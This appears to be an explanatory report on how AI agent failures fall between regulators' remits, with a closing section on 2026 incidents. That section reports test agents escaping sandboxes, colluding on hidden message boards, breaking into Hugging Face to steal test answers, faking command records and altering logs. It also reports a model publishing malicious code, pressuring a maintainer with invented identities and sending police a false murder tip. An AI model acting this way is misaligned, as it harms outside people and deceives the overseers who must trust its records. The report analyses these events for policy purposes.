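# AI agent failures that fall between regulators' remits

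## What is an AI agent, and how is a regulator's remit drawn?

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out actions, such as paying a bill or sending a message, with limited human supervision. A regulator is a public body, and its remit is the set of subjects, firms and conduct over which it has legal power. Legislatures drew most of today's remits when people dealt with a bank, a phone company and a shop separately, but an agent can deal with all three in one task. When such a task goes wrong, several regulators may have power over parts of it, or none may have power over the part that caused the harm.

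### Agents and chatbots

A chatbot that only answers can give a user a list of cheap flights, whereas an agent can also buy the ticket. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) is a voluntary partnership of four UK regulators. The DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) defines AI agents as "increasingly autonomous AI services that can directly impact real-world environments". It reserves the term "agentic AI" for systems in which several agents interact.

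The DRCF treats a service as an agent if it can take in data, make decisions and carry out actions. Being able to search the web is not enough, since many chatbots can do that. An agent works in a loop. It breaks a goal into smaller tasks, chooses a step, carries it out through other software (such as a booking site or an email account), checks the result and chooses the next step. It may also keep a memory of earlier dealings with the user. The definition is wide enough to include systems without a language model, even some recommender systems. In the UK the definition's exact boundary matters little, because the regulators apply existing law to agents. The financial regulator, for example, has no rules specific to them.

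The DRCF's scale of autonomy has five levels. A "tool" does only what the user asks in the moment, an "assistant" proposes steps for the user to carry out, and an "operator" handles a limited job from start to finish once authorised. A "collaborator" starts and coordinates work without constant prompting but needs approval for high-impact decisions, and an "autonomous actor" manages resources with little human help. In March 2026 the DRCF placed most practical uses at the assistant and operator levels and described the collaborator as still mostly theoretical.

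That estimate was soon out of date. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI launched personal agents that it calls dots. Their tasks include scheduling meetings, making travel arrangements and budgeting, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that notices, unprompted, that a television the user bought a few weeks earlier has dropped in price, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. By OpenAI's description, a dot is close to the DRCF's collaborator. The company extended dots to the UK and the European Economic Area on 2 December, and Tech.eu's *OpenAI rolls out AI assistant dots in UK* (2026) says they can, for example, book a flight without supervision.

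Dots can also make purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa and added in November. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, describes how a purchase works. The user adds a card once. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a check such as a fingerprint or face scan, which leaves a record of what the user allowed. The card network then issues a payment token, a stand-in with its own number and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card. At launch Wallet was open only to US subscribers with US-issued cards, and on those terms a British user's dot cannot pay through it. Some businesses also refuse to deal with agents. Amazon stops them from buying on its platform, and United Airlines has announced that it will block them from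 booking tickets.

Mills (2026), in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, a review for the board of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), sorts uses of AI by the role left to the human. A Wallet user is an "approver", who authorises an action the AI has prepared. Constantin reports that OpenAI expects users eventually to hand purchases over entirely, within limits on spending, category or time period. The user would then be what Mills calls an "observer", who sets the limits and watches the results. An approver's consent to a particular payment is on record, but an observer has consented only in general terms, perhaps weeks before, so a dispute about whether a given payment fell within those terms is much harder to settle.

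An earlier OpenAI feature, released to some US users in May 2026, let them connect their bank accounts to ChatGPT and get personalised financial guidance. Quartz (2026) reported that the access was read-only, so ChatGPT could analyse balances and transactions but could not move money. By the DRCF's test, that feature is not an agent. It can still raise questions about financial advice and personal data, because regulators' remits do not depend on whether a product is a chatbot or an agent. Legislatures set most of those remits before either existed.

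### Four ways of drawing a remit

A legislature can define a regulator's remit by activity, type of firm, type of service or type of problem. Remits often combine these.

The FCA's remit over financial advice is defined by activity. A firm needs the FCA's authorisation if it carries on a specified activity, in relation to a specified product or investment, continuously and for commercial purposes. HM Treasury, the UK's finance ministry, sets the boundary of these activities, known as the perimeter, and the FCA can only recommend changes. Mills explains that a personal recommendation based on someone's individual circumstances needs authorisation, but that giving general information, or narrowing the options without recommending one to that person, is usually guidance, which does not count as regulated advice. The test is the same for a human adviser, a website and an agent, so new technology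 does not make it obsolete. Its weakness is that a service may influence people's choices about as strongly as advice does without counting as regulated advice.

Banks are the standard example of a remit drawn by type of firm. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises banks, insurers and the largest investment firms. It examines the whole firm, including how much capital it holds, who runs it and whether its systems would survive a failure. In law, this method differs less from the first than it may seem to, because a firm becomes a bank by getting permission to take deposits, which is an activity. But once a firm is a bank, the PRA can question it about an agent in its back office that customers never use. A software company that offers a similar agent to the public is not a bank, and the PRA does not supervise it. Legislators can extend this kind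 of remit by designation. HM Treasury may designate a supplier whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system, and the FCA, the PRA and the Bank of England then oversee the services it provides to the sector, as Mills describes.

Search engines are an example of the third method. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, oversees online search services regardless of who runs them or what people search for. According to the DRCF, a shop's AI assistant might legally count as a search engine if it gathers prices from several other websites and presents them to a customer, depending on the facts of the case. Its provider would then have to assess and reduce the risk that users encounter illegal content or content harmful to children, duties that a retailer buying a shopping assistant probably wouldn't expect.

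The remit of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, is defined by a type of problem, the misuse of personal data. Because that problem can arise anywhere, the remit covers the whole economy, public bodies as well as companies. If an agent leaks a customer's emails, the ICO needs to establish that someone handled personal data and who was responsible, but not whether the agent was giving financial advice or running a search service. The ICO's power is also limited to that type of problem. If the same agent also bought the customer an unsuitable investment, the ICO could look into how the agent used the customer's data, but the loss on the investment would be a matter for someone else.

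A sector regulator, such as the PRA, deals with one industry, while a cross-sector regulator, such as the ICO, deals with one kind of problem in every industry. Ofcom is partly both, since its telecoms and broadcasting work concerns particular industries but its online safety duties can apply to a website in any industry.

### Why legislatures divide remits

Countries have several regulators instead of one, despite the trouble that boundaries cause, partly because different fields require different expertise. Judging whether a bank could survive a run on its deposits takes different staff, data and ways of thinking from judging whether two radio transmitters will interfere with each other.

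Another reason for narrow remits is accountability to the legislature. Parliament or Congress sets a regulator's objectives and can later summon its head to explain how well it has met them. This works better when the objectives are few. A single body responsible for both fraud prevention and privacy would constantly have to trade one against the other, since catching fraud means looking at people's transactions, and it would settle most of those trade-offs internally. With two bodies, the conflict is more likely to become public.

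Dividing regulation by subject also limits each regulator's power. Regulators can demand documents, impose fines and in some cases shut a business down. When a legislature confines each regulator to a subject, the courts can enforce that limit. In the EU, some of the division is constitutional. The Union has only the powers its member states have given it by treaty, and its Charter of Fundamental Rights requires an independent authority to oversee data protection.

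History also explains some of the division between regulators. In 1934, the US Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission, in the aftermath of the 1929 stock market crash, and the Federal Communications Commission, to take charge of telephone, telegraph and radio. Congress was responding in each case to a problem that people could see at the time. The arguments from expertise, accountability and limited power are good reasons for having several regulators, but much weaker reasons for keeping any particular boundary where it is.

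### Gaps and overlaps

An overlap is a matter over which two or more regulators have power. The DRCF gives the example of a large retailer whose AI assistant recommends products, handles complaints and arranges refunds. Four regulators could have a case against the retailer over this assistant. The ICO might have questions about how the assistant uses customers' data, and the FCA might become involved if the assistant recommends store credit or insurance. Ofcom could have an interest if the assistant searches other sites, and so could the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which protects competition and consumers, if the assistant obstructs refunds.

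A regulatory gap is a harm that no regulator deals with because of how remits are divided. Either no regulator has the power to act, or at least one does but each treats the matter as mainly another's responsibility. Overlapping remits can therefore lead to a gap. If one regulator has sole responsibility for a problem but too few staff to pursue it, that is a different kind of failure, with a simpler remedy. People harmed where there is a gap may still be able to get redress, meaning money back or a decision put right, by suing at their own expense and risk.

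Whether an AI agent creates a regulatory gap depends on the particular harm, so general statements that the law does or does not cover AI agents are not enough to establish it. The DRCF reports that its four members agree that AI agents do not fall outside existing UK regimes. Mills, writing for the FCA, one of those members, warns that general-purpose AI tools (assistants built for many uses, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini) may increasingly shape financial decisions from outside the FCA's perimeter. His review found that around 26% of UK adults trust such tools for financial advice, and that few realise the formal routes to recourse will not apply. These positions can both be right, because an agent that handles personal data is always subject to data protection law, but that law does not protect someone whose complaint is about bad financial guidance.

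Gaps can also be divided into gaps in subject matter and gaps in territory. A gap in subject matter exists when no regulator in a country has power over the conduct, even if the firm is based there. A tool that influences a saver's choice of pension without carrying on any regulated activity could fall into such a gap in financial regulation. In a territorial gap, a regulator has power over that kind of conduct but cannot reach the firm, the evidence or the money, because they are abroad. For example, if a British user's agent comes from an American company and books the wrong hotel through a website in a third country, the British regulator may know which rule someone broke but have nobody within reach to enforce it against.

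Territorial gaps are a serious prospect with AI because so much of the supply is foreign. Financial firms told the Mills review that they depend on a core group of US-based models and a handful of very large cloud companies, and Mills concludes that no single regulator can address such dependencies alone. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation does apply to companies outside the Union that offer goods or services to people inside it. But legal authority over a company is not by itself enough to obtain documents or collect fines from one that has no staff or assets in the EU. Territory also divides power within the EU, between the Union and its member states, and within the US, between the federal government and the states. Closing a territorial gap usually takes another government's help, whereas a legislature can close a gap in subject matter by changing its own law.

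### The main regulators

The table lists the bodies that come up most often. It omits the DRCF because the DRCF is a forum with no regulatory powers of its own.

| Place | Body | What it does | Main basis of its remit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | Authorises financial firms and polices how they treat customers and markets | Activity |
| UK | Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) | Supervises the financial soundness of banks, insurers and the largest investment firms | Type of firm |
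| UK | Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) | Enforces data protection law | Problem |
| UK | Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) | Protects competition and enforces consumer law | Problem |
| UK | Ofcom | Regulates telecoms, broadcasting, radio spectrum and online safety | Type of service |
| EU | European Commission | Enforces EU competition law and, through its AI Office, the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | Problem and type of product |
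| EU | National market surveillance authorities | Enforce most of the AI Act's rules for particular AI systems | Type of product |
| EU | National data protection authorities | Enforce data protection law in each country, with the European Data Protection Board to keep them consistent | Problem |
| EU | European Banking Authority (EBA) | Drafts common standards for banks and payment firms, which other authorities supervise | Type of firm |
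| EU | Consumer Protection Cooperation Network | Links national consumer authorities for joint action on cross-border cases | Problem |
| US | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Acts against unfair or deceptive business practices and unfair competition | Problem, with some types of firm excluded |
| US | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) | Enforces federal consumer finance law | Activity |
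| US | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Regulates securities markets and investment advisers | Activity |
| US | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Regulates communications by wire, radio, satellite and cable | Type of service |
| US | Federal bank regulators | Supervise banks; they include the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency | Type of firm |
| US | State attorneys general | Enforce state consumer protection law and some federal law | Problem, within one state |

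## How can one task fall between several regulators?

Someone who switches broadband provider without an agent makes several decisions, often over several days: which comparison site to trust with her details, which offer to take, whether to accept the terms, how to pay. An agent can take all those steps in one run. The DRCF calls this the "bundling" of actions, or action bundling, and classes it as a risk specific to agents. In its example, a shopping or switching agent does five things:

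1. It collects personal data from several sources.
2. It compares products and recommends one.
3. It accepts the seller's terms and starts the payment.
4. It shares data with third parties so that they can fulfil the order.
5. It sends confirmation messages.

The agent may take these steps in quick succession or in parallel, and the user doesn't experience any of them as a separate decision, but they are legally separate acts. Data protection law covers the first and fourth steps, consumer law covers the second and third (along with financial law, if the product is financial), and rules on electronic messages may cover the fifth. A single complaint about one instruction that went wrong may therefore concern three or four regulators.

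Action bundling is not entirely new, since a human assistant with a client's passwords could do all five things in an afternoon. The law firm Ashurst, in its reading of the DRCF's paper, is therefore a little too strong in calling it a novel risk, unlike data protection and cybersecurity risks, which the firm says agents only intensify. But few people have a human assistant like this, and those who do can ask afterwards what the assistant did and why. Agents make this kind of help available to anyone with a subscription. The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) describes the change as a shift from using tools to delegating outcomes.

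### Rules that depend on a moment of decision

Many consumer rules apply when a person makes a decision. A firm typically has to explain what it will do with her data before she hands it over, warn her of the risks before she invests, and state the price and length of a contract before she signs. She can then refuse, and if she accepts, there is a record of what she knew and agreed to. When an agent clicks through for her, the warning may appear on a page that no human reads, while the record shows a valid acceptance.

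Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report on a three-day workshop of thirty experts. They argue that current consent mechanisms treat consent as a single event, in which a person allows one service to use her data for one purpose. An agent's task can involve many services, and some of its attempts will fail. In their example, an agent trying to book a restaurant gives the user's address to one provider, the booking fails, and the agent moves on to another restaurant while the first provider still has the address. Withdrawing consent halfway through may not help much, because a second agent may carry on as if the consent still held, and other companies may already have stored the data.

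A broad instruction like "cut my bills" is also a problem, because almost any disclosure could count as serving it. The ICO's list of new data protection risks from agents includes purposes that are set too broadly in order to allow for open-ended tasks.

Speed matters because an agent that finishes a task in minutes has usually built on its first mistake before anyone notices it, whereas a person who takes several days can catch the mistake before it leads to a second. Companies that run agents face the same difficulty. Kate Jones, the chief executive of the DRCF, wrote in a summary of talks with firms by the DRCF (2026) that agents "operate at machine pace while assurance runs at human speed". Assurance here means the checks a company makes to satisfy itself that a system works as it should.

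Asking the user to approve every step would restore the moments of decision, but users would probably stop paying attention to them. Jenkins and colleagues point to cookie banners, which have taught people to click without reading, and the DRCF worries about the same "consent fatigue" with agents. Both therefore suggest asking only at some steps. Under the DRCF's suggestion, an agent could stop for permission at set points, such as before it gives out payment details. Jenkins and colleagues suggest that an agent could ask only when it departs from what the user would expect, with a password or similar check for sensitive decisions. They consider where to set the threshold an open question.

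Consent could also expire. Firms suggested to the DRCF that an agent's authority to look for a mortgage should end once the user has secured one. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Mills review calls for consumers to be able to give agents limited authority that they can withdraw and others can verify. These ideas would make it easier to tell whether an agent exceeded its authority, but they do not settle which regulator should deal with an agent that stayed within its authority and still did harm.

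### Six kinds of gap

A regulator can deal with a harm only if the answer to each of the first five questions below is yes. The sixth question is about the regulators as a group.

| Kind of gap | Test |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Does any rule that the regulator enforces apply to this act and to whoever carried it out? |
| Responsibility | Can the regulator identify a person or firm that its rules make answerable? |
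| Fragmentation | Is the part of the harm that the regulator sees large enough to justify a case? |
| Evidence | Can the regulator obtain the records that would prove what happened? |
| Powers | Could the regulator stop the harm or get redress for the person harmed? |
| Inaction | If two or more regulators pass all five tests, does any of them act? |

A harm can fall into a gap between regulators even when together they have everything a case would need, because each lacks a different part of it. For example, a data protection regulator might hold the evidence about a bad investment but have no power to order compensation, while the financial regulator could order compensation but has no rule that covers the firm.

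Coverage gaps are most likely where a legislature has defined a regulator's remit by activity or type of firm. For example, Mills warns about general-purpose AI tools that can shape financial decisions but fall outside the FCA's perimeter. The maker of such a tool may still have to answer to a data protection or consumer regulator, so a coverage gap exists only if no regulator's rules apply to the harm the user suffered.

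Responsibility gaps exist because an agent cannot answer for what it does, so somebody else must. The ICO rejects treating agents as legal entities, even if organisations try to blame them for errors. But each body of law has its own list of roles. Data protection law, for example, puts most duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and fewer on a "processor", which handles data on the controller's instructions. The ICO's list of new risks includes working out who holds which role along an agent's supply chain. Jenkins and colleagues think that regulation exists here, but that its duties are tied to particular roles, settings and sectors and so do not fit a task that runs across all of them. Each regulator may therefore find a firm responsible for the part of the task it regulates, while no regulator finds one responsible for the decision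 that caused the harm.

Regulators choose their cases partly by size, so a fragmentation gap can arise when a harm deserves an investigation as a whole but each regulator sees only a piece of it. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012), a study of US agencies with divided responsibilities, lists working with partial information among the weaknesses of such arrangements. Suppose 300 people have trouble with the same agent, and 100 of them complain to a banking regulator, 100 to a consumer regulator and 100 to a telecoms regulator. Each regulator sees what looks like a minor problem in its own field, and none knows that one product caused all 300 complaints.

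Evidence can be missing even when it is clear who is to blame. Jenkins and colleagues observe that the person supervising an agent may see only its final output, even though the important event happened earlier, in a request to other software or in a subtask the agent delegated. Another company may hold the logs. An investigator who arrives months later also struggles to see what happened, especially if that company is abroad or outside the regulator's remit. Sometimes another regulator already has the records but cannot legally share them.

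Regulators' remits can also conflict over the same log. A detailed log lets an investigator reconstruct what an agent did, but Jenkins and colleagues point out that keeping one can amount to surveillance of the user. A company that deletes its logs early to protect privacy may destroy records that a financial regulator will need.

In a powers gap, a regulator has jurisdiction, and may even win its case, but leaves the harmed person no better off. For example, it may be able to fine a company but not order compensation. Even agencies with nearly the same job can seek different remedies. Freeman and Rossi note that the US Department of Justice and the FTC both enforce competition law. The Department pursues criminal penalties and triple damages, whereas the FTC tends to seek orders about future conduct. Such an order does not help someone who has already lost her savings, unless another body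 can get the money back.

An inaction gap can arise even when every regulator has adequate powers. Professor Buzbee calls this a "regulatory commons" problem, after the tragedy of the commons, in which people who share a pasture overgraze it because none of them bears all the harm. Buzbee argues that when many regulators could act on a problem, they have predictable incentives to neglect it, even if the public widely recognises it. A regulator that takes on a difficult case pays for it from its own budget and may lose, whereas several bodies share the blame if nobody takes it on. Inaction gaps are probably the hardest kind to prove, since a regulator that seems to be doing nothing may be investigating in private or may have reasonably decided that other cases matter more.

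### The savings-and-bills case

An invented case shows how these gaps can arise together. Sums are in local currency so that the same facts can apply in any country. A woman subscribes to a general-purpose AI tool whose maker holds no financial authorisation. The tool has access to her mailbox, bank account and contacts. She tells it to cut her bills and improve the return on her savings, and in eleven minutes it does four things.

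1. It finds her income and account details in her mailbox and passes them to a comparison agent run by another firm.
2. It moves 8,000 from her bank into an uninsured high-yield product, which then fails.
3. It signs a 24-month broadband contract with an exit fee of 240.
4. It sends 40 of her contacts a referral link.

The first three steps clearly relate to what she asked for, and the fourth may too if the link earns her a discount. It is therefore not clear that the tool exceeded its instructions.

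Sharing her details might create a responsibility gap, since the tool's maker and the comparison firm could each say that the other, or the subscriber, decided what to share. It might also create an evidence gap, because the comparison firm holds the records of what its agent received and did next. If the disclosure led to nothing else, a regulator might consider it too minor to pursue.

The 8,000 is her largest loss and the one most exposed to a coverage gap. Whether the tool carried out regulated activities when it chose and bought the product depends on each country's definitions, and the product may fall outside them too. Her bank made a payment she appeared to have authorised, so the bank's supervisor may find nothing wrong with it. There could also be a powers gap. Because the product is uninsured, no deposit guarantee scheme will repay her, and a failed provider may have little money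 left to pay her, even if a regulator orders it to.

An exit fee of 240 is a poor reason to open an investigation, so the broadband contract might lead to a fragmentation gap. It is also unclear whom to investigate. A telecoms regulator mainly has power over the broadband company, which may have sold an ordinary contract to what looked like a willing customer. A consumer regulator might be more interested in the tool. If both could act and each left the matter to the other, there would be an inaction gap.

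Each of the 40 contacts loses a few seconds to an unwanted message, so any one regulator would again see only a small harm. Rules on unsolicited marketing usually cover the businesses that send it, but here a company's software initiated the messages and sent them from a friend's account. If the subscriber counts as the sender, the rules may not cover any business. If the tool's maker counts as the sender, data protection, communications and consumer regulators might all have some authority over the case, and each could wait for another to act.

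One step can also cause the harm in another, and anyone who examined the four steps separately would miss the connection. Suppose the comparison agent learned from her account details that she had 8,000 in savings and steered the tool towards the product that failed. The disclosure of her data would then have led to her loss on a bad investment. A data protection regulator could examine the disclosure but might have no way to recover the money, and a financial regulator that could recover the money might have no power over the disclosure.

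### Is this only ordinary overlap?

Regulators' statements support the objection that these problems are only overlap. The DRCF's four members hold that agents do not fall outside existing UK regimes. The CMA states in *Agentic AI and consumers* that consumer law applies whether a person or an AI takes the decision, although it adds that agents raise new questions about whether the current protections are fit for purpose. If every step has at least one regulator and some have several, governments have long dealt with that situation. Such overlap also has advantages, and Freeman and Rossi list constructive competition between agencies, better expertise and insurance against any one of them failing.

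The objection may well be right for some of the steps. If a consumer regulator and a telecoms regulator can both get the subscriber out of her broadband contract, she is better off than if only one could, as long as one of them does so.

But two regulators with an interest in the same task do not necessarily overlap. *The Dimensions of Allocations of Authority*, a book chapter on how governments divide regulatory power, defines jurisdictions as overlapping only to the extent that they share both a subject and a function. A data protection regulator and a financial regulator may both take an interest in the subscriber's eleven minutes, but the first has power over the use of her data and the second over the sale of investments. Neither can stand in for the other, so she does not get the insurance that overlap is supposed to provide.

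Freeman and Rossi make a similar distinction between giving several agencies the same function and giving each of them part of a larger whole. In US federal water management, some agencies allocate the supply, another protects fish and wildlife, and another is responsible for water quality. None of them has to achieve everything that the statutes together require. A system can also have both overlaps and gaps. Freeman and Rossi report that critics have called US financial regulation both duplicative and inadequate, because several agencies could regulate one institution while some non-bank institutions escaped regulation.

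Mistaking one problem for the other can lead to the wrong remedy. *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation* argues that US financial institutions could choose the weakest regulator, a practice known as regulatory arbitrage, because the regulators' powers were distinct and an institution that chose one could avoid the rest. Experts and policymakers blamed excessive overlap, but the chapter argues that more overlap might have prevented the arbitrage. The same mistake is possible with agents. Better coordination could help regulators put fragments together, share evidence and agree on who should act, but it could not supply a missing rule to cover the maker of the subscriber's tool or a missing power to order compensation.

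Divided regulation has also relied on customers knowing what they did. Someone who shares her details, buys an investment and signs a contract on three different days knows she did three things and can complain about each separately. The subscriber knows only that she asked for lower bills and a better return. The DRCF expects that consumers who use agents may find it harder to identify which organisation to contact about their rights. To do so, the subscriber would first have to reconstruct the four steps, partly from records that belong to a comparison firm she may never have heard of.

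## Have agents already failed in ways that no single regulator covered?

In 2026, AI agents broke into a company's servers, tried to get malicious code into a public software project and sent police a false tip about a murder. No regulator discovered any of these incidents. The public learned of them because a victim, a government testing body or a developer chose to publish an account. All began in tests or internal use, not with a customer's agent, so they are better evidence of how public bodies learn of failures and respond to them than of how often agents cost consumers money.

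### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that a system of AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The agents had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, the digital keys that the company's services use. Staff reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events but could not tell whose agents these were. The company reported the break-in to law enforcement. It had not yet established whether the agents had reached customers' data. After the culprit came forward, the Californian broadcaster KQED reported that this was still unclear.

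On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack during an internal test of their hacking ability, for which it had relaxed some of their usual safeguards. The agents left the test environment and attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI's security team had also noticed unusual activity, but Hugging Face had already begun containing the attack by the time the two companies spoke. A week later, OpenAI added that the agents had used four accounts on four other online services, and that it was notifying the services' owners.

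METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then investigated the agents' behaviour (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They found that between 7 and 13 July about 1,200 agents, each supposedly working alone, used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the test's scoring worked so that they could trick it.

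This inquiry was independent but narrow. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises, according to the part of METR's report that beSpacific (2026) reposted. They took no payment and received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. But their agreement with OpenAI excluded three subjects that a regulator would want to know about: the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of the company's own investigation.

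California had the most obvious claim to be notified of the attack. Its law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at that office, told a state hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". But LawAI, a legal research group, considers it "far from clear" whether the attack triggered a duty to report under the laws of California, New York or Illinois. The lack of a clear reporting duty did not stop California from suing OpenAI over the attack in November.

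The European Commission's AI Office was in a weaker position. Its enforcement powers were not due to start until 2 August, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* also points out that the AI Act's duties on the most powerful general-purpose models apply once a company has placed a model on the market. OpenAI says the model chiefly responsible for the break-in was a research model that it never released, so those duties may not have covered it.

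In a separate case, the German wiki incident, OpenAI's agents used wiki sites as makeshift message boards. OpenAI did report it to the EU, but nobody has explained which obligation the report was meant to satisfy. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, sets a reporting deadline of five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm. TNW notes that there is no obvious deadline for reporting an agent's unintended behaviour if nobody can point to a concrete harm.

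### Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's announcement, according to TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In one of Anthropic's cases, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site where programmers download code. Fortune (2026) reports that the package was available for about an hour and that 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model then obtained and used that company's credentials.

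Anthropic had found three such incidents by 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some records, and in August, while preparing material for METR, the company discovered a fourth incident, which had happened in January. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed the fourth incident on 9 September. The company says it has notified everyone affected.

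All four incidents occurred in tests that the same outside partner had built. Anthropic's models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. If one of the intrusions had caused a large loss, the victim would have had at least two companies to pursue, and each could have pointed to the other's part in the mistake.

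### The AI Security Institute's test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research organisation that tests advanced models, not a regulator. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. An agent that AISI had asked to solve a hacking exercise on a simulated network was instead acting against real people on the internet.

AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions in 10 of the exercise's 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

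AISI stopped the tests within an hour of the alert and published its report on 4 August, a week after the discovery. It notified GitHub, which confirmed that some of the actions broke its terms of service and helped to remove what the agent had left behind. AISI also contacted other affected parties and arranged to discuss an outside review with METR. The report does not mention any referral to a regulator.

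How much harm the test did depends on what counts as harm. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) agrees on the number of runs but describes Mythos 5's actions as having "impacted real people and organizations". Both descriptions are fair, because the maintainer lost time dealing with a fictitious person and other people received deceptive messages, but nobody is known to have lost money or data. Few regulators would open a case over that, even though the same conduct could have done great damage if the maintainer had been less careful.

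The cause is also open to dispute. Anthropic built the model, but AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a mistake in AISI's instructions made the exercise appear impossible to solve within the intended limits. AISI accepts that its choices partly enabled the behaviour, but says the agent sometimes did the same when the instructions were correct.

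Later experiments make it harder to blame the test's design alone. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the exercise in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results.

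### The false murder tip and other websites

On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form on a Philadelphia police website that asks the public for information about unsolved murders. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

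Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days later. The company took another nine days to tell the police, who had known nothing about it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press account, reports that the police then found the tip in the website's records. The system had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to an investigator. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" and said technology companies must stop their systems from giving false information to law enforcement.

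The tip was one of several cases that Anthropic made public on 9 October. In others, Claude ran commands on an outside organisation's server, submitted a form on another government website, or reached data that required payment or an access token. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) calls the real-world impact "minimal" and reports that some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. The company notified each agency and briefed the White House. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

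The only government-wide response on record came from the White House, which told AI companies to secure their systems, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

### Which gaps the incidents show

The table applies the six tests for a regulatory gap to the three main cases.

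| Kind of gap | Hugging Face break-in | AISI test | Anthropic's website cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Partly: reporting laws did not clearly apply, but California has sued | Unclear | Unclear |
| Responsibility | No, once OpenAI came forward | Possibly: developer and tester both contributed | No: Anthropic built and ran the agent |
| Fragmentation | Slightly: four other services were each affected in a small way | Yes: several small harms to different people | Yes: agencies at three levels of government |
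| Evidence | Yes: OpenAI held most of the records | No: AISI held the records and published its findings | Yes: only Anthropic's logs identified the source |
| Powers | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Inaction | Not in California | Not shown | Not shown |

The clearest gap is in the evidence. The Philadelphia police had the false tip on file for almost three months, but nothing in it showed that a machine had written it. They had no reason to think Anthropic was involved, so they could not have complained to a regulator about the company. Hugging Face had a detailed log of the attack on its systems but still could not identify the attacker.

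Records can also be unreliable. Greenblatt reports that in more than 7% of the transcripts from the Hugging Face incident, agents made it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. The examples the investigators saw were easy to spot. The agents also altered some activity logs, though not the ones OpenAI used to produce the transcripts. An official who asks a company for its logs will increasingly need the expertise to judge whether an agent has tampered with them.

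Anthropic's website cases fit the pattern of fragmentation. A police department, a state agency and a federal agency could each have found one strange form or request and treated it as spam. Only Anthropic could see that its models were responsible for all of them. The four services whose accounts OpenAI's agents used are a smaller example, since the agents only read two of the accounts and the owners might never have noticed.

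Responsibility was easier to settle than usual because OpenAI and Anthropic were running their own agents. They could not blame a customer's instructions or another firm's software, and both came forward. The AISI test is closer to commercial use in this respect, since one organisation built the model and another decided what it could access. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the incidents had raised questions among policymakers about liability, disclosure and containment.

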